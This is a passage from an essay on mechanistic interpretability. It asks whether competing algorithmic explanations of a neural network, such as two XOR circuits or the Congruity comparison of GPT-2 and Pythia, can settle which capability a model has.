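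For example, a child who solves the puzzle with shapes and faces may be using the three comparisons. If she is, and she can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should also be able to solve it with shapes and arrows. This assumes she treats the arrows as new inputs to the same steps. An invented translation that fits only the original cases gives no reason to expect that. Geiger and colleagues therefore favour algorithms whose variables are native to how a system works.

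This reply deals well with the extreme translations in the proof, and it fits the finding that a translation for the indirect-object task failed on new names. Geiger and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which variables found with linear translations helped predict how models would handle variations of a task.

But good predictions don't guarantee a single explanation. Both logic circuits would give correct answers about arrows if they received the right 0s and 1s. Choosing between them would require looking at what happens when the system is damaged or retrained, and even then several algorithms might explain the results equally well. Geiger and colleagues accept that good explanations depend partly on what people want to predict. If they are right, and if the best explanation determines which capability a model has, then which capability it has would also depend partly on what people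 want to predict.

### Treating equivalent explanations as one

Perhaps the mechanist doesn't need a unique description if the competing descriptions are equivalent. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. On this proposal, researchers could establish that two models work the same way without describing how they work.

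The researchers' test, Congruity, compares two models. They first make variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect the task, so each variant should still use the original's algorithm. They then check whether a model's internal states are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. They measure closeness by how well a linear map can turn one set of states into the other. If a model is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0. If it is closer only half the time, the states don't distinguish the two models and the score is 1.

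Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the test also detected broad similarities.

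They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task. The average score was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit across GPT-2 models and a different one across Pythia models. The test is a useful advance because it can compare models that learned their internal representations separately. But models in one family also share much of their design and training, which could make their states similar for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

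The proposal doesn't remove the ambiguity within a single network. Two algorithms for XOR can both match one network even though other networks match only one of them. The algorithms would then not be equivalent, and it would still be unclear which one the first network uses. The definition also depends on which translations are permitted. Sun and Toneva point out that if one allows every translation and describes a model only by its inputs and outputs, all circuits with the same behaviour count as implementations of the same interpretation.

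Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, consider a system whose variables fall into blocks, one for each step of an algorithm. They prove that a re-description is guaranteed to preserve every match of this kind only if it doesn't mix the blocks. It may change the variables within a block or move them to new positions.

The translation between the two logic circuits fails this condition if D₁ and D₂ are separate blocks, because B₂ depends on both. That is a principled reason to count the circuits as different mechanisms. But Zaghw and colleagues take the blocks as given, so their theorem doesn't provide a way to divide a trained network into blocks.

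### Relations among parts and relations among capabilities

An algorithm can be described without mentioning any other capability, but it is still a pattern of causal relations. In the first logic circuit, B₂ is the step that depends on the third and fourth objects and affects the answer. Geiger and colleagues say that this role, given what the inputs and outputs stand for, makes B₂ represent whether the two objects match. Lewis defines mental states in a similar way. A mechanist who identifies capabilities by their algorithms therefore uses something like an anchored network, with steps in place of capabilities.

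The mechanist seems better off than the strict relational theorist, because a researcher can pick out a neuron by its position and change its activity without knowing what it or any other neuron does. The network's weights determine the effects of that change. The causal relations therefore connect things that are already distinct, whereas a strict relational theorist has to get the identities of capabilities from their relations. This is also why we can tell the two logic circuits apart. If D₁ and B₁ are physical parts, changing B₁ alone alters the answer, but changing D₁ alone doesn't.

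The two views also leave different questions open. Relations among capabilities may fail to distinguish addition from translation, whereas the competing explanations of Méloux and colleagues' network differ only in how they say it computes XOR.

However, the mechanist's advantage is greatest at the level of individual neurons and weights, where hardly any two models are alike. To say that two models share a capability, the mechanist has to describe their mechanisms more abstractly, as steps such as comparing or carrying. Finding those steps requires translating neurons and weights into them, and the mechanism may not be unique because different translations can give different algorithms. Restricting the translation, disabling parts and trying new inputs can all rule out candidates, but nobody has shown that together they leave exactly one algorithm. Several of these checks also depend on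 the task, because researchers need to know what counts as a new sum or a right answer before they can test an algorithm's predictions.
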